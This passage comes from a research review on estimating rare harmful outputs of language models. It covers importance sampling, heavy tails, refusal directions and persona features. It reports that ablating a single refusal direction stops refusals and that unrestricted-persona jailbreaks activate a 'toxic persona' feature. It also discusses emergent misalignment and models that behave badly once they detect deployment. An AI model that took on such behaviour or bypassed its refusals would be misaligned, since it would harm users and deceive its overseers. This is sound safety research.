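|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The Gaussian fit is barely better than a constant, even though it has four parameters tuned on each distribution. The mean and standard deviation of the margin are therefore very poor guides to how often these tokens appear. This is evidence against a Gaussian margin, but not necessarily for a single big jump. The margin involves a maximum over 48,261 rival tokens, so it wouldn't be exactly Gaussian even if every logit were.

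ITGIS has the lower loss on the one-layer model (1.37 against 1.55), but MHIS does better on the four-layer model (1.48 against 1.92). Wu and Hilton believe this is because larger models are harder to approximate with linear functions and more often behave in ways that depend on interactions between tokens. They did not test this explanation separately, but the results for individual distributions fit it. One distribution consists of prompts such as "A for American R for Return", ending with a random letter and the word "for", so the natural continuation depends on how positions relate to each other. On these prompts, the loss for ITGIS rose from 0.80 at one layer to 2.30 at four, hardly better than a constant estimate, while the loss for MHIS fell from 1.23 to 0.55. The best temperature for ITGIS rose from 0.45 to 3.34, so it worked better on the four-layer model with a much weaker additive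 tilt.

The pattern isn't universal. On Spanish tokens ITGIS still beat MHIS at four layers, 1.66 to 2.19.

If the explanation is right, some rare tokens in the four-layer model come from conjunctions, for which the largest-term share over prompt tokens is not well defined. The experiment did not record how much each component contributed to a failure, so we can't tell from it whether the excess came from one component or many.

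### When recombining two parts helps

QLD has an advantage over ordinary sampling only if both parts contribute to the failure. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two independent standard normal variables, $a$ and $b$, and three alternative conditions for the target token to appear: $a > 10$ (no split), $a + b > 10\sqrt{2}$ (an even split), and $a + 2b > 10\sqrt{5}$ (an uneven split). Each condition has the same probability $p$.

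To see how many samples each requires, write the condition as $ua + vb > t$ with $u^2 + v^2 = 1$. The left side is then a standard normal variable, so $p$ is roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$. Among $n$ samples, the largest $a$ is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, and so is the largest $b$. Because QLD combines every $a$ with every $b$, it can pair these two. It therefore finds its first success when

$$(u+v)\sqrt{2\ln n} \approx t, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n \approx p^{-1/(u+v)^2}.$$

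With no split, $u + v = 1$ and QLD needs about $p^{-1}$ samples, the same as ordinary sampling. With an even split, $(u+v)^2 = 2$ and it needs about $p^{-1/2}$. With the uneven split, $(u+v)^2 = 9/5$ and it needs about $p^{-5/9}$. For a token with probability $10^{-9}$, QLD therefore needs about a billion samples with no split, 32,000 with the even split and 100,000 with the uneven split.

Wu and Hilton do not consider heavy tails, but we can infer from the same argument that a single big jump removes the gain. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent Pareto variables with $\Pr(X > x) = x^{-3}$, and let the token appear when $a + b > x$. The largest of $n$ draws of either variable is about $n^{1/3}$, so the largest $a$ and the largest $b$ add up to more than $x$ once $n$ is about $x^3/8$. Since $p$ is about $2x^{-3}$, this is $1/(4p)$ samples. QLD may therefore find a success a little sooner than ordinary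 sampling, but the number of samples it needs still grows like $p^{-1}$, because in most failures one part supplies nearly all of the sum, and pairing the samples in new ways does not produce more of these large values.

A jump that moves both parts at once causes a worse problem. Suppose one feature jumps on one prompt in a million and raises $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ by half the required amount each. The true failure probability is $10^{-6}$. After recombination, both increases appear together in only one synthetic vector in $10^{12}$, so QLD underestimates the probability by a factor of a million.

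When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved but then levelled off, still behind the importance-sampling methods. An uneven split only makes the estimate noisier, and more samples would have fixed that. The remaining error must come from treating $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ as independent when they are only uncorrelated, so QLD's mediocre losses don't show that rare tokens come from single big jumps.

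Extrapolation can also work when no search can find an input that produces the output, an advantage this experiment could not show. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a number from which the input is practically impossible to recover. Importance sampling returns zero because it cannot find an input with a given hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

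### Splitting a rare event into common steps

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu replaced QLD's recombination with adaptive multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of common ones. The method starts with 2,000 activation vectors and computes the margin of each. It sets a threshold that 40% of them exceed, discards the rest and copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again. Each copy then takes 900 small random steps that keep it above the threshold, so that the copies spread out. This repeats with a higher threshold each time until the margin reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the surviving fractions. Estimating a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 rounds.

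The random steps need a formula for the probability of each activation vector. Parulekar and Liu whiten the activations and model each coordinate as an independent draw from a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, whose tail falls like $x^{-5}$. In tuning runs, a Gaussian model gave a median loss 5.12 times as high as the matching Student-t model's.

The difference was much larger in the hardest case, which was 12 target tokens on hexadecimal prompts in the two-layer model. With a Gaussian distribution, the estimate was at least 1,000 times too low for 92% of these tokens. With a Student-t distribution, which has a heavier tail at fewer degrees of freedom, the share was 50% at ten degrees of freedom, 8% at five and 0% at three. On English words and Python tokens, the choice of distribution made little difference.

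These are the most direct results on activation tails in a study of rare outputs, and they favour heavy tails. But the comparison changes the variance as well as the shape of the tails. The published algorithm gives every coordinate a scale of 1, so a Student-t variable with five degrees of freedom has a variance of 5/3, while the Gaussian and the whitened activations have a variance of 1.

The extra variance alone could explain much of the improvement. Suppose that a margin weights all 512 coordinates equally and that a failure lies six standard deviations from the mean under the Gaussian model, where its probability is about $10^{-9}$. Even if the sum stays Gaussian, raising the variance from 1 to 5/3 puts the failure at 4.6 standard deviations and increases its probability 1,700-fold, to $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$. A fair test would give both models the same variance.

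A heavy-tailed model would not settle whether failures come from many small deviations or one large one, either. In this example, most failures under the Student-t model still come from many small deviations. This is because a single coordinate would have to jump by about 136 to cause a failure by itself, and the probability that any of the 512 does so is only about $10^{-7}$. The whitened axes are also partly arbitrary, so a jump along one of them need not correspond to anything in the network.

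Parulekar and Liu also tried a version in which one random factor multiplies all the coordinates. On hexadecimal prompts, it lowered the share of severe underestimates from 8%, or one token out of 12, to 0%. In this version, a single large factor makes a vector extreme, but it does so by enlarging every coordinate.

### Rankings that depend on the loss

QLD overestimated the probabilities of rare tokens, and the error was greatest for the rarest ones. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to heavy-tailed structure in the activations that whitening does not remove. QLD would be right on average if $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ were independent, so consistent overestimates suggest that the two are favourable together less often in real activations than in recombined ones. A jump that raised both would tend to make QLD underestimate, so the overestimates are weak evidence against such jumps for these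 tokens.

The ranking of the methods depends on how the loss weighs underestimates against overestimates. Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they did not need Wu and Hilton's fitted curve, which requires the true probabilities that the methods are supposed to estimate. When the loss penalized both kinds of error about equally, splitting had an average loss of 27.6 in the four-layer model, compared with 47.0 for QLD, 380 for MHIS and 707 for ITGIS. When it penalized underestimates more, QLD had the lowest loss, 857, compared with 4,547 for splitting, because QLD's errors are mostly overestimates.

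Both versions rank the importance-sampling methods last, although they came first in Wu and Hilton's results. For the rarest tokens, these methods often found no prompt that produced the target and returned exactly zero. The fitted curve had turned those zeros into small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the QLD code that had made QLD look worse than it was.

The comparison on the rarest tokens is partly noise. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in $2^{32}$ prompts, so its measured frequency has a relative standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently under the even-handed loss. Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD.

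Both methods may count activation vectors that no prompt produces. The estimate then includes failures that can't happen.

### Estimates without any samples

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did without samples altogether. They studied MLPs with random but known weights and asked for the average output over Gaussian inputs. (The wide-network theorems discussed earlier do the reverse: they fix the input and average over the weights.)

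The method describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. Formulas derived from the weights and the activation function convert the cumulants of one layer into those of the next. Tracking more orders gives a better estimate but takes more computation. The method suits wide random networks because each neuron adds up many small contributions, which makes the activations nearly Gaussian.

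Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the last layer exceeds 3 in networks of width 256. They kept cumulants up to the third order and gave ordinary sampling a similar amount of computation, enough for 5,695 samples. Sampling becomes useless below a probability of about $1/5{,}695$. The cumulant method had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around $2 \times 10^{-6}$, and outperformed all the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than $1/5{,}695$.

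We should not expect the same accuracy when failures come from rare jumps. For example, suppose a standard normal quantity also jumps by 10 with probability $10^{-6}$. The jump raises the probability of exceeding 5 from $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$, but it changes the third cumulant by only 0.001. An estimate based on three cumulants stays at about $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, more than four times too low. The jump has a large effect on the sixth cumulant, changing it by 1, but the method would have to track six cumulants to include this effect.

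*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center's blog post about the paper, describes a similar obstacle in trained networks, where particular higher-order deviations can matter much more after training. The method would then need extra information, which the researchers call advice, about which deviations to track. They hope to update this advice at each training step, but have not yet shown how.

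### Sampling when one term dominates

Exponential tilting does not work for heavy-tailed terms because their moment generating function is infinite, as *A Fast Simulation Method for the Sum of Subexponential Distributions* (2014) notes.

In a neural network the terms are bounded, so a tilted distribution always exists, but it may be of little use. In the earlier example, the sum of 100 Pareto terms exceeds 202 with probability $8 \times 10^{-4}$, usually because one term reaches 54 or more. Suppose each term is capped at 1,000. Tilting enough to raise the average sum to 202 puts most of the extra weight on terms close to the cap, which real failures hardly ever contain. The typical failure has one term just large enough to push the sum past 202, but the tilt makes a term of 60 only about 2.4 times as common.

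Hazard-rate twisting multiplies the density by $e^{\theta\Lambda(x)}$ instead of $e^{sx}$, where $\Lambda(x) = -\ln\Pr(X > x)$ and $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. After normalisation, the new tail is $\Pr(X > x)^{1-\theta}$. When $\theta = 2/3$, a Pareto tail of $x^{-3}$ becomes $x^{-1}$, so large values are much more common. For an exponential variable with mean 1, $\Lambda(x) = x$ and the method reduces to ordinary tilting. *An Improved Hazard Rate Twisting Approach for the Statistic of the Sum* (2014) reports that earlier work proved the method asymptotically optimal for sums of independent, identically distributed subexponential terms, which means roughly that the number of samples needed grows more slowly than any positive power of $1/p$.

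Twisting every term in the same way does not work for all problems. In *On the Efficiency Loss of State-independent Importance Sampling*, Bassamboo, Juneja and Zeevi (2005) consider a running total that must exceed a high threshold before it falls below zero, with terms whose tails resemble power laws. They prove that no state-independent scheme, meaning one that draws each term without regard to the total so far, is asymptotically optimal here. An intuitive reason is that terms should be ordinary again after one large jump, and such a scheme can't make that change.

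Other methods adapt the sampling distribution as they go. Dupuis, Leder and Wang, in *Importance Sampling for Sums of Random Variables with Regularly Varying Tails*, choose a new one for each term based on the earlier terms. *On importance sampling with mixtures for random walks with heavy tails* (2009) uses a mixture of the original distribution and another one, such as a scaled-up copy, and gives conditions under which the relative error stays bounded however rare the event becomes.

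The simplest solution uses the single big jump directly. Asmussen and Kroese, in *Improved Algorithms for Rare Event Simulation with Heavy Tails*, start from the identity

$$\Pr(S_n > x) = n\,\Pr(S_n > x,\ X_n \text{ is the largest term}),$$

which holds because each of the $n$ terms is equally likely to be the largest. One of their estimators draws only the first $n-1$ terms and then calculates the chance that the last one is the largest and takes the sum over $x$. As Asmussen and Kortschak (2012), in *On Error Rates in Rare Event Simulation with Heavy Tails*, write it, the estimate from one draw is

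$$n\,\bar F\bigl(\max(M_{n-1},\ x - S_{n-1})\bigr),$$

where $\bar F(y) = \Pr(X > y)$, and $M_{n-1}$ and $S_{n-1}$ are the largest and the sum of the terms drawn.

In the Pareto example, 99 typical terms give an estimate of $6.5 \times 10^{-4}$, the same as the earlier one-jump estimate. The estimate is about $4 \times 10^{-4}$ if the 99 terms come out one standard deviation lower, and about $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ if they come out one standard deviation higher. Every draw gives a useful estimate without having to contain the jump.

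Using this estimator on a language model would require a list of components that are close to independent and a known tail for each. But the components of a margin depend on each other, and researchers don't know the tail beyond the observed range. The estimator would also do badly if failures came from many small deviations, since it simulates $n-1$ ordinary terms and relies on the last one to supply the whole excess.

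### What single-token tests leave out

The targets in these experiments were rare tokens, not harmful ones. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out. They are concerned about behaviour that involves long outputs or actions in the outside world, such as forming and carrying out a plan. The probability of a harmful answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the forms it can take, so no single token's probability determines it.

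The prompts were also unlike real ones because each token was drawn independently, so they contained no sentences, instructions or conversations. Drawing tokens independently also removes much of the correlation between features that makes extreme sums more likely, so failures caused by many small deviations could be more common in deployment than in these tests.

Wu and Hilton are also interested in models that behave well in training but badly when they detect signs of deployment. Catching such a model would require a distribution of prompts that includes those signs with at least some small probability. The estimator would then have to find the signs, which may be a combination of several cues. None of the eight distributions tests this.

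The published comparisons do not measure the largest-term share, but a researcher could calculate it from the reference runs of $2^{32}$ prompts each. A token with probability $10^{-6}$ appears about 4,300 times in such a run. The researcher could save those prompts, split each margin into its components and compare each component with its average on ordinary prompts. This would show whether the excess for that token came from one component or many, although only in a small model and for one way of dividing the sum.

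## Harmful behaviour traced to internal directions

Much of the internal evidence about harmful behaviour comes from experiments that change a model's activations along a chosen direction. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes their component along it. If steering along one direction makes a well-behaved model harmful, then one large deviation is enough to cause harm, but this doesn't show that harm normally arises that way.

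### One direction for refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so many harmful answers are failures to refuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, such as a request for three health benefits of yoga.

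Refusal in these models therefore depends heavily on a single number, the reading along this direction. But that number is a sum, and *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) mentions work that traced the earlier features feeding into it. Suppose the reading adds up 100 such contributions, each with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 4. The total is normally about 10. It could fall to 4 because all 100 contributions drop to 0.04, or because one drops to −5.9 while the rest stay at 0.1. Ablation sets the total to zero directly, so it can't show which of these happens in a natural failure.

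A direction can also combine many features. Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) are directions for character traits, which researchers can extract automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that each vector is the difference between the average activations of two groups of responses, and that subtracting it suppresses the trait. This difference is always a single vector, however many features contribute to it. If 50 features with perpendicular directions are each 0.2 stronger when the trait is present, the vector has length 1.4, and steering along it strengthens all 50.

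*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines what one refusal direction contains. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of 50 features from a dictionary of 32,768. The refusal direction combines several features of tone, such as hedging, official language, politeness and apology. Only one of these features produces the opening word of the refusal (typically "As"), and the direction's causal effect comes from that word.

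The same search found no comparable feature for wrong answers. The strongest features there reflected the topic, phrasing and formatting. This could be because wrong answers come from many weak influences, or because each comes from a different strong one. Suppose there are 1,000 features, and a different one jumps by 10 to cause each failure. Averaged over all failures, every feature rises by 0.01. The averages would be the same if all 1,000 features rose by 0.01 in every failure. A search for features that failures have in common therefore can't distinguish one large deviation from many small ones if the large one can occur in a different feature each time.

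### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes makes it harmful on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activation rose most after fine-tuning, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

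The strongest feature, "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and steering away from it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. It led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. Other features had different effects. For example, a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of harmful behaviours, and none matched the effect of any single feature. This suggests that several features contribute to the misalignment that fine-tuning produces.

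In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. They hand-picked about 30 features per model whose descriptions suggested a link to harm, then asked each steered model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. The table gives the percentage of answers that were misaligned but coherent.

| Model | Features steered | Features that induced misalignment | Best single feature | Fine-tuning, worst of three datasets |
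|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

In the two Gemma models, one feature caused more misalignment than fine-tuning did. A single deviation can therefore be enough, at least when it is as large as in these experiments. But only 25 of the 126 hand-picked features worked. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with random features from the pool that fine-tuning had shifted most. Even at each feature's best strength, these produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2–5% for the hand-picked ones. The features with strong effects are therefore few and unrepresentative.

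A direction taken from a misaligned model might only describe the change fine-tuning made, not cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by extracting its directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing them with matched random directions. It also cites a finding that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction. This is good evidence that fine-tuning repeatedly uses something already in the model. However, the evidence concerns a lasting change to the weights, which may differ from what goes wrong when an unchanged model fails on one prompt in a million.

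*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival explanation, that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different personas apart. It proposes testing this by fine-tuning on harmful data while preserving the model's answers in the role of various personas. If the assistant still became harmful, a shift towards a harmful persona would be enough to cause the behaviour without this damage.

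### Refusal spread over several directions

Researchers later found that more than one direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They found cone-shaped regions with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

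Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because removing one changes what later layers compute. Wollschläger's group therefore looked for directions whose removal leaves the readings along the others unchanged at every layer, and found several. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, removing more of these directions weakened refusal further. Removing four or more weakened it more than removing the original single direction did, though each direction after the fourth added less.

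The group concludes that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, but a single mechanism could produce a similar pattern. Suppose the refusal signal lies along one direction, an equal mixture of five perpendicular directions. Removing one of the five lowers the reading along the mixed direction by a fifth, and removing all five brings it to zero. The signal counts as one component or five depending on the choice of axes, as the margin does.

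*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, each category had its own direction, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6 between them. But steering along any of them had much the same effect. On a test set where the model normally refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, steering raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal.

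Removing directions gave a different result. Ablating one category's direction reversed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals on a varied set of harmful prompts, while ablating a direction derived from all the categories reversed 81%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a core and that each adds its own features.

A failure to refuse may also start at different stages. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising a request as harmful and for refusing it. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) suppress the refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful. Joad and colleagues also mention refusal features that stay dormant until an intervention suppresses earlier ones. If these backups also work on ordinary prompts, at least two things must go wrong for a failure to occur naturally,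 as with the events discussed earlier that require several jumps.

### How much the top features explain

The ideal evidence would be the share of an effect that the top 1, 10 or 100 features recover. Joad and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They averaged the directions of the top-ranked refusal features in each category and steered with the result, trying between 1 and 15 features. About ten worked best. The remaining features may still contribute, because a plain average gives every feature the same weight, so each weaker feature dilutes the stronger ones.

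They also rebuilt each category's refusal direction from its top-ranked features, this time weighting each feature by how active it was. The average cosine similarity to the original direction was between 0.85 and 0.97, so the rebuilt directions account for roughly 72–94% of the originals' squared length (the square of the cosine similarity). A few features therefore explain most of an average refusal. These figures describe correct refusals, though, and failures could involve different features.

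A sparse autoencoder also leaves part of every activation unexplained. As *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) sets out, its sum of features only approximates the activation, and the difference is the reconstruction error. (Researchers sometimes call it dark matter, as in the title of *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).)

This error makes the largest-term share uncertain. Suppose the margin in some failure is 10 above its mean, with 4 supplied by the strongest feature, 2 by all the other features together, and 4 by the error. The largest-term share is 40% if the error consists of many small effects, but 80% if it arises because the autoencoder underestimated the strongest feature. The problem may be worse for rare failures, because an autoencoder trained on ordinary text is unlikely to learn a feature for something that almost never appears there.

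### Sufficient causes and natural causes

A feature that causes harm when researchers amplify it may rarely reach that strength on its own. If a model fails on one prompt in a million, and the feature reaches the required strength on one prompt in a billion, the feature can explain at most 0.1% of the failures. Steering experiments measure what happens after researchers amplify the feature, so they don't measure how often it reaches that strength without intervention.

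The pushes are large. In their first round of tests, Wang and colleagues added a vector about 40% as long as a typical activation vector. If an activation's length were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its component along any one direction would be about 1/64 of that length, so this push would be about 26 times the ordinary size. An active feature can be much stronger than that average, so it is more relevant to compare the push with the feature's own range on natural prompts.

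Vetter found that fine-tuning changed only 7–27% of features, and that a small fraction of features accounted for most of the total change. However, how much a feature changed did not predict how strongly steering with it induced misalignment. The features that induced the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also failed to reverse it across the fine-tuned models, which suggests that they were sufficient to cause harm but that the harm from fine-tuning did not consistently depend on them.

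Changing an internal feature can remove harmful behaviour without showing that the feature caused it. A Gemma 2 model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 27.5% of the time. Suppressing a feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced this to about 1%, and strengthening a feature for polite uncertainty reduced it to 1.25%. Each intervention removed about 95% of the misaligned answers, so these percentages can't be separate shares of the cause, because they would add up to about 190%.

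Models can also give harmful answers when the best-known feature, the toxic persona feature, is barely active. Wang and colleagues found this in versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on human-written text, including harmless code, which sometimes gave answers that a grader marked as misaligned. These appeared together with incoherent answers, and the researchers suspect that the models were producing garbled text that sometimes happened to be malicious. This seems closer to an accumulation of small errors than to one strong feature, but they did not measure the individual contributions.

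Some evidence instead favours a single large deviation. On 15,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, the toxic persona feature was most active when the prompt told the model to adopt an unrestricted character. Its peak activation was higher on a prompt of this kind than on a harmless one about 96% of the time. These prompts activate the feature strongly without any steering, as a single large deviation would require. The feature responded less to other kinds of jailbreak, which presumably work through other features.

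Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by the average activation of each of 23 features that induce misalignment, which gives some evidence about the features' natural tails. Between roughly the 1,000th and the 30,000th document, the activation fell by a factor of 3 to 15. The factor would be 1.6 for a Gaussian quantity centred on zero and 2.0 for an exponential one. The larger drop could mean that the features are heavy-tailed, or that they are light-tailed but usually inactive. For example, if 5% of documents activate a feature and its strength in those documents is exponentially distributed, the factor is 7.7. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the activations of documents ranked far above the 1,000th.

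In the same study, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on harmless versions of the medical, legal and security datasets. These models gave only about three misaligned answers out of roughly 2,900. The feature analysis averaged over all prompts, so it doesn't show what happened inside the models during these rare failures.

### Measuring the largest-term share in real failures

What would settle the question is the distribution of the largest-term share over naturally occurring failures, measured in the way suggested earlier for rare tokens. If $c_i$ is a component of the margin in a failure and $\mu_i$ is its average on comparable prompts where the model behaved well, then

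$$\text{share} = \frac{\max_i\,(c_i - \mu_i)}{\sum_i (c_i - \mu_i)}.$$

Repeating the calculation with the 10 or 100 largest terms would show how quickly the excess accumulates. The reconstruction error should appear as a separate term, so readers can see how much it could change the answer.

If most failures occur on chemistry questions but the averages come from prompts on all topics, every chemistry feature will appear to contribute to the excess. The averages should therefore come from comparable prompts, in this case chemistry questions that the model handled safely.

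Removing the largest component and checking whether the failure disappears is a poor test of whether that component caused most of the failure. For example, when the sum of 100 standard normal terms exceeds 60, the total is typically only 1.6 above the threshold, while the largest term is about 3.1. Setting that term to zero would bring the sum back below 60 in roughly 85% of cases, although it supplied only 5% of the total. When a rare failure barely crosses the threshold, many components can look decisive if researchers remove them one at a time.

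The researcher should report the whole distribution of shares, because an average can mislead. An average share of 50% could mean that one component supplies half the excess in every failure, or that half the failures come from one large deviation and the other half from many small ones.

Repeating the measurement at several thresholds and recording which component is largest each time would also help to distinguish heavy tails from one component with an unusually large variance.

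The main obstacle is collecting enough failures. It takes around 100 to estimate, within about 10 percentage points, how often one component supplies more than half the excess. If the model fails once in a million attempts, collecting them requires about 100 million attempts. Steering the model to fail more often would avoid most of those attempts, but the extra failures would partly reflect the steering direction the researcher chose.

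## Rare harmful completions across tokens, turns and prompts

A harmful answer usually runs to dozens or hundreds of tokens, and the model samples each one given the prompt and the tokens before it. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole completion $x_1, \dots, x_T$ to a prompt $c$ as a product:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

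The logarithm of a completion's probability is the sum over tokens described earlier. In this sum, a single big jump is one very improbable token, and a conspiracy is a long run of mildly improbable ones.

### Two routes to one in a million

Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer with probability $10^{-6}$. The first token might have probability $10^{-6}$ and every later token might be nearly certain, so the first token accounts for almost all of the answer's negative log-probability. Alternatively, 20 tokens might each have probability 1/2 while the rest are nearly certain, since $0.5^{20}$ is also about $10^{-6}$. Each of those 20 tokens then accounts for about 5% of the negative log-probability.

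The theory of tails gives no reason to expect rare harmful completions to come from one very improbable token rather than many mildly improbable ones. A token's surprisal is its negative log-probability. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the chance of sampling a token whose probability is below $e^{-s}$ is at most $Ve^{-s}$. Surprisal is therefore light-tailed, whatever tokens came before, and the theorem about subexponential sums does not apply. As with exponential terms, only the total matters, so one token with probability $10^{-6}$ is about as improbable as 20 tokens with probability $1/2$ each. Which route is more common depends on how many harmful answers take each one.

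A low log-probability doesn't mean an answer is unusual, either. If the tokens of an ordinary 100-token answer have a geometric mean probability of 1/2, the whole answer has probability $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$. The model produces some answer of this kind every time. A harmful answer that results from 20 token choices, each with probability 1/2, contains no odd token, because ordinary text is full of such choices too.

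### Where the risk rises

A more useful sum tracks the risk of harm as the answer grows. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, define the prefix value function $\psi_t$ as the probability that an answer with these first $t$ tokens will end in the rare event. Before the first token, $\psi_0$ is the failure probability $p$. When the answer is complete, $\psi_T$ is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. For every harmful answer, therefore,

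$$\ln\frac{1}{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\frac{\psi_t}{\psi_{t-1}}.$$

Each term measures how much one token raised or lowered the risk. The terms add up to the same total for every harmful answer to that prompt, so the largest term's share of that total is meaningful for completions.

Let $p$ be $10^{-6}$ again. Suppose a compliant opening token has probability $2 \times 10^{-6}$ and half of the answers that begin with it are harmful. This token raises the risk from $10^{-6}$ to 0.5 and accounts for 95% of the sum. Now suppose instead that the model passes 20 points, and at each one it is equally likely to continue towards harm or turn away from it permanently. Each step towards harm doubles the risk and accounts for 5% of the sum.

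The ratio $\psi_t/\psi_{t-1}$ is also how many times as common a token is among harmful answers as among all answers with the same beginning. In the first case, harmful answers differ greatly from ordinary sampling at one token and hardly at all afterwards. In the second, they differ modestly at 20 points, much as exponential tilting shifts every term a little.

A token is sometimes called a forking token if the model's choice there strongly affects the outcome. If safety training mainly changed how answers begin, the important forking tokens would be among the first few tokens, and a model that had started to comply would usually continue. If training also taught the model to stop midway, a harmful answer would require the model to keep complying at several later forking tokens as well.

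Liu and colleagues introduce $\psi_t$ to analyse the error of a sampling method and say it is generally intractable to compute. But a researcher who already has a harmful answer could estimate it by cutting the answer off at various points and sampling continuations from each. A thousand continuations per point would be enough to estimate risks above about 1%. This would show whether the risk reached that level in one step or several, but the much smaller risks earlier in the answer would need a better estimator.

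### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. They took one greedy answer per request, in which the model always picks its most probable token, and then sampled 10,000 more. A separate model scored the answers on a five-level scale from 0 to 1, and scores of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
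|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request with a $10^{-4}$ risk of a harmful answer per sample has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 samples. The typical risk for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore probably of that order or higher, although its greedy answers look safe. More samples can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

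With this many samples, rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests with only safe answers would still have at least one answer flagged as harmful. Even if every flagged Olmo answer was a mistake, a uniform error rate of about 1 in 50,000 would explain Olmo's 17.9%. Unless the judge errs more often on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, mistakes could not account for most of that model's 74.0%.

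These counts don't show whether a harmful completion came from many small deviations or one large one. When the greedy answer is safe, a harmful sample must depart from the most likely token at least once, and possibly 50 times.

Angell and colleagues avoided drawing 10,000 samples for every request by using importance sampling with a steered version of each model that gives harmful answers more often. On the harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 steered samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones, and across all their tests they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate risks of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 steered samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would include a harmful answer only about 5% of the time.

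Another test used harmless but leading questions, 20 for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and 20 for hallucination (made-up facts). Steering helped more with sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

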